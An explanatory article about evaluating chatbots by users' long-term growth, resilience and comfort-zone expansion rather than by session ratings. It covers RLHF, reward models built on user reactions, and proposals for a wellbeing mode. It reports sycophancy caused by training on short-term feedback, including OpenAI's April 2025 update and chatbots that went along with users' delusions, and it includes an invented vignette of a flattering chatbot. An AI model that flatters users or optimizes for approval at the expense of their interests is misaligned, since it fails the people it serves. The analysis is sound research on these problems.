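# Judging AI systems by users' long-term wellbeing: personal growth, emotional resilience and comfort-zone expansion

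## What it means to judge an AI system by its long-term effect on users

Developers mostly tune and test chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees) on users' short-term reactions, such as whether they like a reply, click on a post, keep watching, or come back the next day. Some researchers argue for judging these systems instead by what happens to users over weeks, months or years, particularly whether they grow, cope better with adversity, and take on situations they used to avoid. The idea goes back at least to 2009, when it concerned only recommender systems. Much of the newer work is about chatbots.

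Ruth, an invented user, has spent six months covering the Saturday shifts of a colleague who left. She needs to tell her manager that she will stop, and she dreads it. Every evening for 30 days, she describes her day to a chatbot and goes over what she might say. The chatbot is sympathetic, agrees that the manager is unreasonable, tells her she is right to wait for a good moment, and offers another draft of her opening sentence. She gives it a thumbs-up on 26 of the 30 evenings. The month is a success by session ratings and an even greater one by usage, but at the end of it she has not spoken to her manager and is still working Saturdays.

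Suppose instead that on the fourth evening the chatbot asks Ruth to name a date for the conversation, then plays the manager and refuses her request. She finds this unpleasant and gives a thumbs-down. On the ninth day she talks to the manager. It goes all right, and she gets every second Saturday back. She opens the chatbot four more times that month, mostly for recipes. A developer who compared the two versions by ratings or visits would release the first version.

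Whether Ruth had the conversation is also an imperfect measure. She might have spoken up on day nine without a chatbot, so a developer would have to compare many users like her, some using one version and some using the other. Her manager might punish complaints, in which case waiting was sensible. Low usage is ambiguous too, because people stop using a tool when it has solved their problem or when it is useless.

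OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) uses nearly the same case, a user preparing for a tough conversation with a boss. The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to what is useful, but Ruth's month would score perfectly on daily returns even though it was wasted.

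### Terms

Session satisfaction is how much a user likes a reply or conversation, judged during it or straight after. Engagement is how much people use a system, which companies measure by clicks, time, messages or return visits. A long-horizon outcome is an effect on the user that appears days, weeks or longer after the interaction. A return visit a month later doesn't count as one, because it measures use of the system rather than how the person is doing.

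Wellbeing has two broad senses. Hedonic wellbeing is feeling good and being satisfied with one's life. Eudaimonic wellbeing, from Aristotle's word for flourishing, is functioning well, including growth, purpose, autonomy and good relationships. Ruth's pleasant evenings add a little to the first and perhaps nothing to the second. Scholars still disagree about which account of wellbeing is right. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by people from the AI field, describes theories that define it as pleasure, fulfilled desires, met psychological needs or living by one's values, and accepts imperfect measures as good enough to work with. It also notes that time on a site is easy to record, while a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship depends on the rest of a person's life, most of which no app can observe.

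Three narrower terms matter most for the proposal. Personal growth is lasting development of a person's abilities, self-understanding or character. Emotional resilience is coping with or recovering from adversity better than expected given its severity. Comfort-zone expansion is a lasting increase in the range of situations a person will enter and can manage despite discomfort.

Personal growth, emotional resilience and comfort-zone expansion are different things, and a person can easily have one without the others. A pianist can improve for years and still be distraught for months after a bad review, having grown in skill but not become more resilient. A widower who is sleeping, working and seeing friends again soon after a death that hit him hard has been resilient, but may not have grown. Someone who learns to drive on motorways after avoiding them for a decade has a wider comfort zone,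 but may take the loss of a job as badly as ever. Growth can even reduce the range of situations a person enters, as when a recovering drinker comes to understand that he should stay out of pubs.

Ruth's one conversation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If she speaks up once, shaking, and never does it again, her comfort zone has not expanded. We can observe her resilience only if something goes wrong, for instance if the manager refuses and she recovers within the week. A user who has an easy year provides no evidence about resilience, whatever a questionnaire might add.

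### How preference-based training and ranking work

Preference-based training means training a model towards the replies that raters or users prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Developers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals rate each reply, and training makes higher-rated replies more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

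People cannot rate every reply during training, so developers build a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators compare replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

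P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. The annotator here is guessing how satisfied someone else would be with the session.

Annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained instead on the reactions of people using Meta's chatbot. They list several usable signals, including thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the heart emoji, which users attach to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. They built a reward model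 that estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, using a million examples in which hearts were oversampled to one in ten. They then trained three versions of a language model, all with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, but with hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, the latter from about 0.10% to 0.128% of messages. The replies became more cheerful, and among common uses the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the highest weight, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat and the model had learned this pattern.

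The reward model scores a reply using only the reply itself, Ruth's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, so nothing that happens after she closes the app can change the score. Han and colleagues did look further ahead when they chose their signal. They found that a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds that the user was still active on days 8 to 14. They take this as a link to long-term satisfaction, but it is a link between liking and returning, and Ruth did plenty of both in her first month.

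OpenAI met a related problem when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic (it agreed with or affirmed users when the facts or their own interests did not warrant it), and the company began to withdraw it within days. In an early statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

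Recommender systems choose among existing items instead of writing new text, but the arithmetic is similar. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. The core of a typical ranking algorithm, they explain, is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

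Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on this item, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.25, while a post with a 15% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.20. If the weights were equal, the second post would rank higher. On the social network X, the model predicts 15 actions for every candidate post, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. They include likes, replies, shares and how long a user lingers, along with negative actions such as blocks, mutes and reports.

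Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already ran short surveys about single items ("is this item worth your time?") and trained models to predict the answers, though one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature based on one to two weeks of data, but teams often also check their goals over six to twelve months by comparing users with a group that never received the new features. These longer comparisons still usually measure impressions, active users and the quality of items, so a company can track people for a year without learning much about their wellbeing.

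Users' wellbeing is hard to use as a measure of a system's success. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to how feeds rank content rarely shift users' answers about their wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Feeds may matter less to wellbeing than critics suppose, or the experiments may be too short and too small to find an effect that would still be worth having across millions of people.

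### The idea from 2009 to the present

Rodriguez and Watkins (2009), in *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, proposed that recommender systems should evolve into "eudaemonic systems", which promote human flourishing. Recommenders of the time worked mainly by matching. For example, if two customers of an online shop had bought many of the same things, the shop offered each what only the other had bought. Rodriguez and Watkins objected that each service held data on only one part of a person's life, so a film service could never suggest the right novel for the beach. They wanted to combine public data sets into one picture of the person and the world, and to recommend jobs, partners and places to live as well as books.

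Their most ambitious version would meet a need before the person felt it. Users would have to take on faith that the algorithm knew best, and "the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path." This is hard to reconcile with growth as later writers understand it, because a person whose difficulties are all removed in advance gets no practice at handling them.

By 2016 the concern had shifted to the data designers relied on. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argued that designers had come to trust what users do and ignore what they say they want. For example, Netflix mainly measured whether people watched films, which could not distinguish viewers who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it. The paper reasoned that when users' words and behaviour disagree, either they do not know their own desires, and behaviour is the better guide,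 or they are unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, and recommendations based on past behaviour will entrench it. Clicks alone cannot show which explanation is right. The paper also described an energy-saving recommender that ranked measures by difficulty, from switching off lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and could suggest steps that matched what a person was able to do. Of the early designs, this recommender comes closest to comfort-zone expansion.

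At the same conference, Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson presented a paper on recommender systems for self-actualization, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term for realizing one's potential. Its successor, *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization*, explains the motive, which is that systems that extrapolate from past likes may narrow people's perspectives and promote complacency. A later paper, *Beyond the top-N* (2018), proposed showing four extra lists of recommendations alongside the usual best matches to help users develop and understand their own tastes. This is a modest kind of growth, since a person's taste in films can mature without the rest of their life changing.

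Industry moved in smaller steps. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes how companies that had rewarded clicks, and got misleading headlines as a result, began to measure the time people spent on a page. In 2017 and 2018, Facebook added "meaningful social interactions" to several of its systems as a proxy for wellbeing, meaning a quick measure that stands in for an outcome that is slow or hard to measure. When the paper was written, nobody had published how the change affected users. The paper suggests showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking them, after some reflection, how well it matched their goals. Someone who enjoyed each evening of use might still rate the month poorly.

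*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) brought language models into the discussion. It challenged the assumption of "revealed preferences", the economists' idea that people's choices show what they truly want. If that were so, addiction would be impossible by definition, and longer use would always mean greater benefit. Lehman argued that engagement favours whatever people can keep doing for a long time, which tends to be familiar and comfortable, while growth is usually unfamiliar and uncomfortable.

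Lehman illustrated the point with a simulation in which an agent wanders a grid and tries to satisfy five needs in order, from shelter up to self-actualization. Useful squares differ in how strongly they attract the agent and how fast they satisfy the need. Lehman then had an optimization procedure redesign the grid. When the procedure maximized the number of needs met, engagement rose as a by-product. When it maximized engagement, both rose for a while, but then the grid filled with squares that attracted the agent strongly and satisfied its need for belonging slowly, and engagement stayed high while flourishing fell.

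The simulation is not evidence about people, because Lehman built in the possibility that attraction and satisfaction could diverge. It does illustrate how a signal can track benefit well when a developer first checks it, then stop doing so once the developer optimizes for it. A correlation like the one between hearts and return visits therefore offers limited reassurance. Lehman proposed "machine love" rather than simply maximizing flourishing, which has no agreed measure and could lead a system to become paternalistic or manipulative. Machine love means supporting people's growth in the directions they choose, without the machine pretending to have feelings.

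Work on chatbots grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, as did their use. In its May 2025 account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen even a year earlier. Position papers followed, including *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what the system should aim for, whereas Rodriguez and Watkins had asked users to trust the algorithm's definition of a good life.

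## The case that pleasing users now can fail them later

Ruth's wasted month is one case of a general argument about how developers train chatbots. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train chatbots largely towards replies that people approve of at the time.
2. In some areas of life, the reply people approve of often differs from the reply that helps them later.
3. Training enlarges the difference, because it turns a mild preference for pleasing replies into a nearly uniform style.
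4. Tests that end with the conversation do not detect the harm that follows.

The conclusion is that developers should judge chatbots in those areas by what happens to users afterwards. It also depends on the value judgement that developers owe users more than replies the users approve of, which no experiment can settle. The four steps are mostly claims of fact, and the evidence for them is uneven.

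### The evidence for each step

Companies' own accounts support the claim about approval, though they also train for other things. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness and safety. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own replies according to written principles. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach depends less on people's ratings but generally still judges replies in isolation.

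The case depends mostly on the claim that what users approve of now can differ from what benefits them later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, begin with everyday examples. An athlete can be uncomfortable during training and proud afterwards, and someone can enjoy snacks and scrolling while knowing that neither does them good. People also get used to pleasures, so a series of small lifts in mood may have no lasting benefit. For evidence specific to chatbots, they cite experiments in which sycophantic replies made people more dependent and less inclined to act considerately, and one in which people followed a chatbot's personal advice without any gain in wellbeing. The advice experiment is weaker support than it looks, since advice can be useless without being harmful.

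Their example is a user who keeps asking what to make of ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer is that the other person is probably busy, which may well be true. A user who hears this every few days for weeks may put off looking honestly at the situation, yet no single answer is bad enough for an annotator to mark it down.

The claim that training enlarges the difference rests partly on mathematics and partly on observation. The best-known example is OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025. Anderson and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as credit assignment. When a good outcome takes weeks to appear, it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies contributed to it, so training follows immediate signals.

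The claim about tests is close to true by definition, because a test that ends today cannot record how someone is doing next month. It could still record a sign that predicts how they will be doing, if researchers found one. Anderson and colleagues also draw on press reports of people who developed delusions over days or weeks of conversation with a chatbot. In one case, the user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, and the chatbot continued the story they had been building together. A reviewer who saw only one of the chatbot's messages might have found it acceptable. The reports show that this can happen but not how often, and some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot.

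### A worked example

Consider two invented styles of reply to someone like Ruth, who has one session a day. She rates the soothing style 8 out of 10 every time. She rates the challenging style 7, but each session leaves her coping slightly better, which adds 0.1 points to every later day. If a day's score is the rating plus the coping bonus from earlier sessions, the totals after n days are:

soothing: 8n

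challenging: 7n + 0.1 × (0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = 7n + 0.05n(n − 1)

| Days | Soothing | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 14 | 112 | 107.1 |
| 21 | 168 | 168 |
| 30 | 240 | 253.5 |

From day 12, each day goes better under the challenging style, but its cumulative total does not pass the soothing style's until day 22. The soothing style would still win a two-week test, the usual length on the platforms Cunningham and colleagues describe.

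Pairwise comparison favors the soothing style no matter when it is run. If the one-point difference in rating becomes a one-point difference in the reward model's score, then under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would choose the soothing reply 73% of the time. This is still true on day 25, because both candidate replies are addressed to the same woman after the same 24 sessions, so the coping bonus is identical for both and cancels out. Collecting more comparisons would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

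Training can amplify the annotators' preference for soothing replies. A common form of RLHF maximizes the reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting away from the original model. If training fully optimizes this objective, it multiplies the original model's odds of using the soothing style by e^(1/β). If the original model used each style half the time, β = 1 gives soothing replies 73% of the time, in line with the annotators' preferences. With β = 0.2, the odds become 148 to 1, and the challenging style almost vanishes even though annotators preferred it in more than a quarter of comparisons.

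The example does not show that challenging people is better for them. The two styles' totals are equal on day n = 1 + 2 × (rating gap ÷ daily gain). Halving the daily gain to 0.05 moves that point from day 21 to day 41, so the soothing style has the higher total at the end of the month. If each gain wears off after ten days, the bonus never exceeds one point and the challenging style never makes up its early losses. Trials would need to measure how large such gains are and how long they last. The totals also count a point of coping as equal to a point of liking, and a developer would have to justify that weighting.

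### An opt-in mode for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. This mode would be for emotional support and everyday guidance, such as advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. They don't want it to replace the ordinary chatbot, because they think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding, summarizing and looking things up.

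They organize the design around three tensions, labelled "When", "Who" and "How". "When" is the conflict between immediate and long-term benefit. Current training counts a reply as a success if the user endorses it at the end of the turn, whereas the new mode would later check for regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals.

The "who" conflict is between the user and everyone else. If a man asks for help winning an argument with his sister, only he can give the reply a thumbs-up. Anderson and colleagues would add constraints against harm to other people and to shared facts, and check whether a model challenges some groups of users more than others.

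The "how" conflict is between obeying users and guiding them. Anderson and colleagues argue that today's assistants act only as a compliant concierge, except when they refuse for safety reasons. OpenAI's users complained when its model was too affirming and complained again when a later one seemed cold, which suggests that no single manner suits everyone. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them, and a coach that challenges them. If Ruth asked for another draft of her opening sentence, the concierge would write it, the collaborator might ask what she expects the manager to reply, and the coach would point out that this is the ninth draft and ask her to set a date. The coach would have to explain its reason briefly, in terms of goals Ruth had stated, and she could overrule it or switch roles. The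 proposal's main safeguard against paternalism is this freedom to overrule, though Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

The mode would also look for patterns across conversations, including repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep, and reliance on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It would respond gradually, perhaps by slowing the exchange, naming the pattern and asking whether the user wants a different role before suggesting outside help.

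Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first uses features of a single reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side. Researchers would have to check beforehand that these features predict outcomes that matter. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, though someone must still define a good outcome. The third compares whole courses of conversation and favors those that end in less regret. In the worked example, a developer using the third method would find the better style directly if they waited at least 22 days.

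Anderson and colleagues argue for retraining a model to act as a coach rather than relying on written instructions, which they say would keep conflicting with what the model learned in training and might lose their effect over time. This prediction is testable, but they report no test of it and have not built the coaching mode.

If users choose for themselves, the people who would gain most from a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one, a problem the paper does not resolve. Ruth, offered a menu in her first week, would probably have chosen sympathy. Free choice also makes the mode hard to evaluate. People who pick a coach are presumably readier to change, so they might do better over the following months even if the coach were useless. A provider could avoid this bias by offering the mode to a random half of users and comparing everyone in that half, including those who declined,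 with the other half.

### Four kinds of long-term cost

Denton and colleagues at Google call the problem "alignment myopia", a focus on what users prefer now with too little attention to what follows. In a review published in November 2026, they compare the immediate value of chatbots with their possible long-term drawbacks under four headings.

| Facet of wellbeing | Value now | Possible cost later |
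|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work, help with missing skills | Weaker critical thinking, recall and expertise |
| Social health | Advice, companionship, practice at social skills | Less tolerance of friction with people, withdrawal |
| Affective wellbeing | Relief from distress, support at any hour | Emotional dependence, lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Exploring who one is without being judged, more confidence | Less trust in one's own judgement, loss of purpose in work |

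The entries on the left are easy to pick up from ratings because users feel them immediately. Those on the right develop over months, and some appear only across a whole society. For example, Denton and colleagues speculate that if many people get quick answers from a chatbot instead of learning things themselves, they may also contribute less to the shared knowledge that everyone, including AI developers, draws on.

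On resilience, Denton and colleagues suggest that someone who brings most of their troubles to a chatbot may become less able to tolerate disagreement, or a friend who takes a day to answer, because a chatbot rarely gets angry or disappointed and has no needs that compete with the user's. But they also cite work suggesting that rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make a person more confident in the real one. A chatbot could therefore widen a user's comfort zone if the rehearsal leads to the real conversation, or narrow it if the rehearsal becomes a substitute.

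The evidence behind the table varies greatly in strength. On expertise, Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who found early gains in productivity and then a gradual erosion of skill. The entry on resilience has weaker support, from a qualitative analysis of people who had become emotionally dependent on Replika, a companion app, and an experiment on how satisfying people found human company after weeks of using a sycophantic chatbot. Neither study measured how well people recovered from setbacks, so the fall in resilience is a plausible inference from related findings.

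Denton and colleagues argue that training on short-term approval can worsen these risks, but they don't claim it is the only source of them. A person may lose a skill simply because a machine now does the work, however the developer trained it. Denton and colleagues also don't want developers to give up immediate usefulness or replace it with a single fixed idea of welfare. They ask for methods that identify when short-term and long-term aims agree and when they conflict.

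They conclude from recommender systems that a longer horizon is not enough by itself, since platforms that adopted "long-term value" as a goal mostly defined it as retention. Better measures, such as diaries and panels that follow the same people over time, are difficult to run on a large scale. It is also hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour, and the findings usually arrive after the developer has finished training the model. Denton and colleagues call for new training signals to address these problems but do not build one.

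### Proposals to aim at flourishing directly

Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about illness and much less about living well. By their account, models once refused almost no harmful requests and now refuse more than 97%, but a model that meets this minimum standard can still flatter users instead of telling them the truth. They suggest that training models towards good qualities might reduce sycophancy as a by-product, so that developers would not have to correct each fault after it had hurt someone. They support this mainly by analogy with studies in which exercises from positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms. They acknowledge an advantage of the older focus on preventing harm, which is that people agree more readily about what is harmful than about what is good.

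Developers who aim for flourishing need a way to measure it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. It combines them into Return on Flourishing, a measure modelled on return on investment. The measure estimates how much an AI system changes flourishing compared with not having the system, and weighs this against the system's costs, its risks and other uses of the money. A gain on one dimension cannot make up for an unacceptable loss on another, so a companion app that improved users' moods while they lost their friends would not pass.

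The comparison with life without the system is the most useful part of the measure, because ratings and return visits leave it out. Ruan and colleagues have not yet calibrated the weights on the dimensions or tried the measure in the field, and they say it is not ready to serve as a reward for training AI. Its six dimensions do not include personal growth or resilience, so anyone interested in those would have to fit them under "emotional" or "spiritual".

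### What developers have promised

Anthropic has made the most explicit commitment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Claude should consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what the user wants now, and should not encourage reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection. Relying on Claude for a piece of code is fine if the person doesn't want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude should give emotional support to people who come for it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

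Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friendship does them good, not out of compulsion. They see supporting a person's growth as a mark of real care, but consider moralizing disrespectful. Reflective endorsement is a promising test for a case like Ruth's. At the end of the month, she would probably not endorse having spent 30 evenings on drafts. But Claude would have to guess this on the tenth evening, when she was asking to continue.

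In an August 2025 post, OpenAI rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. It also committed that if someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through and not give them a verdict. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing. That is partly true, but people who have become dependent on a product keep subscribing too. OpenAI said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the measures and reported no results.

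The company went further in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". That is close to the eudaimonic idea of wellbeing.

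*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities are most needed. OpenAI adds that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants takes away that person's agency. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but should not act as though the user had already changed their mind.

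Mowshowitz thinks the new version has a similar philosophy to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. When a model has to consider a user's long-term benefit, the common cases are difficult. Most people can see why someone should pause before sending an angry email, but it is much less clear what a model should do when a tired user politely asks for one more draft.

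These are all statements of intent. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and promise to report discrepancies in the documents published with each model. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

Even perfect compliance by the model would not show how its users fare. A developer could show that its chatbot always invites people to reconsider angry emails without knowing whether those people kept more of their friends. Finding out requires following people over time. OpenAI staff helped run one such study, a randomized trial of extended chatbot use led by Cathy Fang, but Ruan and colleagues point out that it had no group that went without a chatbot.

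### Objections

User satisfaction is often a good guide. Someone who asks for a bug fix can see whether the program runs, and users know things about their own lives that no developer does, such as whether a manager punishes complaints. Anderson and colleagues accept much of this, which is why they limit their proposal to personal guidance. But the limit is hard to draw by subject, because the same bug fix may be all a professional with a deadline needs, while a student who will sit an exam alone may need the practice instead. Anthropic's approach of asking whether the person wants to improve separates the cases better than a list of topics would, at least for users who say what they want.

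Comfort is sometimes what a person needs. If a man's mother died this morning, challenging him to set a goal for the week would not help him cope and might set him back. In terms of the worked example, the soothing style would be better for him over any period. Comfort can also do lasting good. Denton and colleagues cite findings that companion chatbots reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had a moderate number of social ties.

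Anderson and colleagues reply by distinguishing emotional support from endorsement. A chatbot can acknowledge that Ruth is exhausted without agreeing that she is right to wait. This distinction removes the supposed choice between kindness and honesty, but it doesn't address timing. Sympathy was probably right on Ruth's first evening and wrong by her twentieth, and a chatbot has only her messages to judge when that changed.

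Many uses of AI have nothing to do with personal growth. Someone who wants a recipe converted from cups to grams does not want an arithmetic lesson, but a developer who scored every conversation for growth would end up with a model that gave one. An opt-in mode would avoid imposing such lessons on everyone. Another remedy is to assess the person over a month instead of scoring each conversation. Ruth's recipes would then count neither for nor against the chatbot, which would be judged on whether she was still working every Saturday.

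That remedy depends on finding out how her month went. Critics doubt that companies can do so reliably or without intruding, because few users answer follow-ups, the answers are biased, and the questions concern people's private lives. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already shape people's lives by optimizing for engagement, without auditing the long-run effects, and that follow-ups could be voluntary and collect very little. This is a fair criticism of present practice, but it doesn't show that follow-ups would be more accurate. A survey after a month may be no better than a thumbs-up if the users who answer it are mostly the ones who are doing well.

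## Measuring personal growth, resilience and comfort-zone expansion

Even if every user answered a follow-up survey, the answers would be of little use unless the questions could detect growth, resilience or a wider comfort zone. Psychologists have written questionnaires for growth and resilience, mostly to compare one person with another. To judge a chatbot, researchers need to do something harder and measure how much the same person has changed over a few weeks or months.

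### Personal growth

The standard questionnaire comes from the psychologist Carol Ryff. In *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?* (1989), she objected that the usual measures of wellbeing had little theory behind them. She drew on Maslow and other psychologists who had described maturity, and identified six parts of functioning well: self-acceptance, good relationships, autonomy, purpose in life, personal growth, and mastery of one's surroundings. The questionnaire has a separate set of statements for each part.

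*Ryff Scales of Psychological Well-Being* (2021), from the Center of Inquiry in the Liberal Arts at Wabash College, includes a nine-item version of the growth scale. People rate how far they agree with each statement, from 1 to 6. One statement, in paraphrase, is that it matters to have experiences that challenge one's view of oneself and the world. Four of the nine concern attitudes to new things, which could change within a month. Another four concern a person's development over the years, and a 50-year-old's answers to those should be much the same a month later, whatever a chatbot did in that time. The last is the proverb about old dogs and new tricks, which is a belief about people in general.

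Researchers who want to save time use shorter versions, which are less precise. Ryff and Keyes (1995), in *The Structure of Psychological Well-Being Revisited*, interviewed 1,108 American adults by telephone, using three statements for each part of wellbeing. The growth statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.40. Alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with one another, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Ryff and Keyes chose dissimilar statements to cover the whole idea of growth, and they note that alpha tends to understate reliability. But a Polish translation of the short scale had an alpha of only 0.43 in *Disease Acceptance and Eudemonic Well-Being Among Adults With Physical Disabilities*.

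A trial that uses a noisy scale needs many more participants. Researchers usually express a result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). A d of 0.2 usually counts as small. If a chatbot produces a true growth effect of 0.2, but only 40% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the measured effect will be about 0.13 (0.2 × √0.40). To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a developer would need about 980 people in each group, compared with about 390 with a perfect measure.

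The short scale also leaves little room for improvement. Ryff and Keyes's respondents averaged 15.7 out of 18, so the average person could gain only 2.3 points, less than one standard deviation. The longer versions are more reliable and would be better for a trial. Growth is worth measuring separately because Ryff and Keyes found that questions about happiness and life satisfaction missed important parts of what their six scales covered, so a developer who measured only happiness could overlook growth entirely.

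### Asking people how much they have grown

A simpler method would be to ask users once how much they have grown. Researchers who study recovery from trauma have measured growth this way for decades with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, in which people rate how far each of 21 possible changes, such as taking up new interests, has happened as a result of their crisis.

Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, compared the growth people report after trauma with measured change. Students completed questionnaires on the areas of life covered by the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, then completed them again two months later. In between, 122 of them experienced a traumatic event. The growth these students reported looking back was generally unrelated to the change in their scores. It was also associated with rising distress,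 whereas measured growth was associated with falling distress. The inventory therefore has poor construct validity, meaning that it does not accurately measure growth. Believing that one has grown may be a way of coping.

Later studies mostly agree. Corman, Rubio and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes*, followed stem-cell transplant patients in France. After five months, the patients reported moderate growth, averaging 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet their before-and-after scores showed a reliable improvement in only 5.6% of patients and a reliable decline in 40.8%. The correlation between reported and measured growth was 0.25. The "before" scores came from the week of the transplant, which was not a typical week for the patients, and many patients died or dropped out before the study ended.

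Poor memory is probably not the main cause. Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019) repeated the student study in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* and added a question about how the students had been doing at the start of term. The students remembered fairly accurately, and their recollections correlated at 0.59 with the ratings they had given at the time. But among the 64 who had experienced a trauma, the growth they credited to it did not correlate significantly with measured change. People seem to misjudge how much a particular event changed them, even when they remember fairly well how they were doing before.

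This matters for chatbots because "How much has this assistant helped you grow?" has the same form as the inventory's questions. Ruth might answer warmly after her 30 wasted evenings, partly to make sense of them. Asking how she is doing now and again in a month avoids that problem and can also detect real change. Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) combined 122 studies that measured people repeatedly and found a positive trend in self-esteem, relationships and mastery after major life events, whether good or bad, which suggests that growth does not require suffering.

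### When a person's yardstick moves

Before-and-after scores have a weakness of their own, which psychologists call response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, define it as any case where a real change in the thing itself does not fully explain the change in people's answers. They describe three causes:

- **Recalibration:** the person's idea of what a number means changes. Someone rates a bad back at 5 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3.
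- **Reprioritization:** the parts of a good life change in importance, as when friendships come to matter more than fitness after a disabling accident.
- **Reconceptualization:** the idea itself changes. After a depression, a person may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

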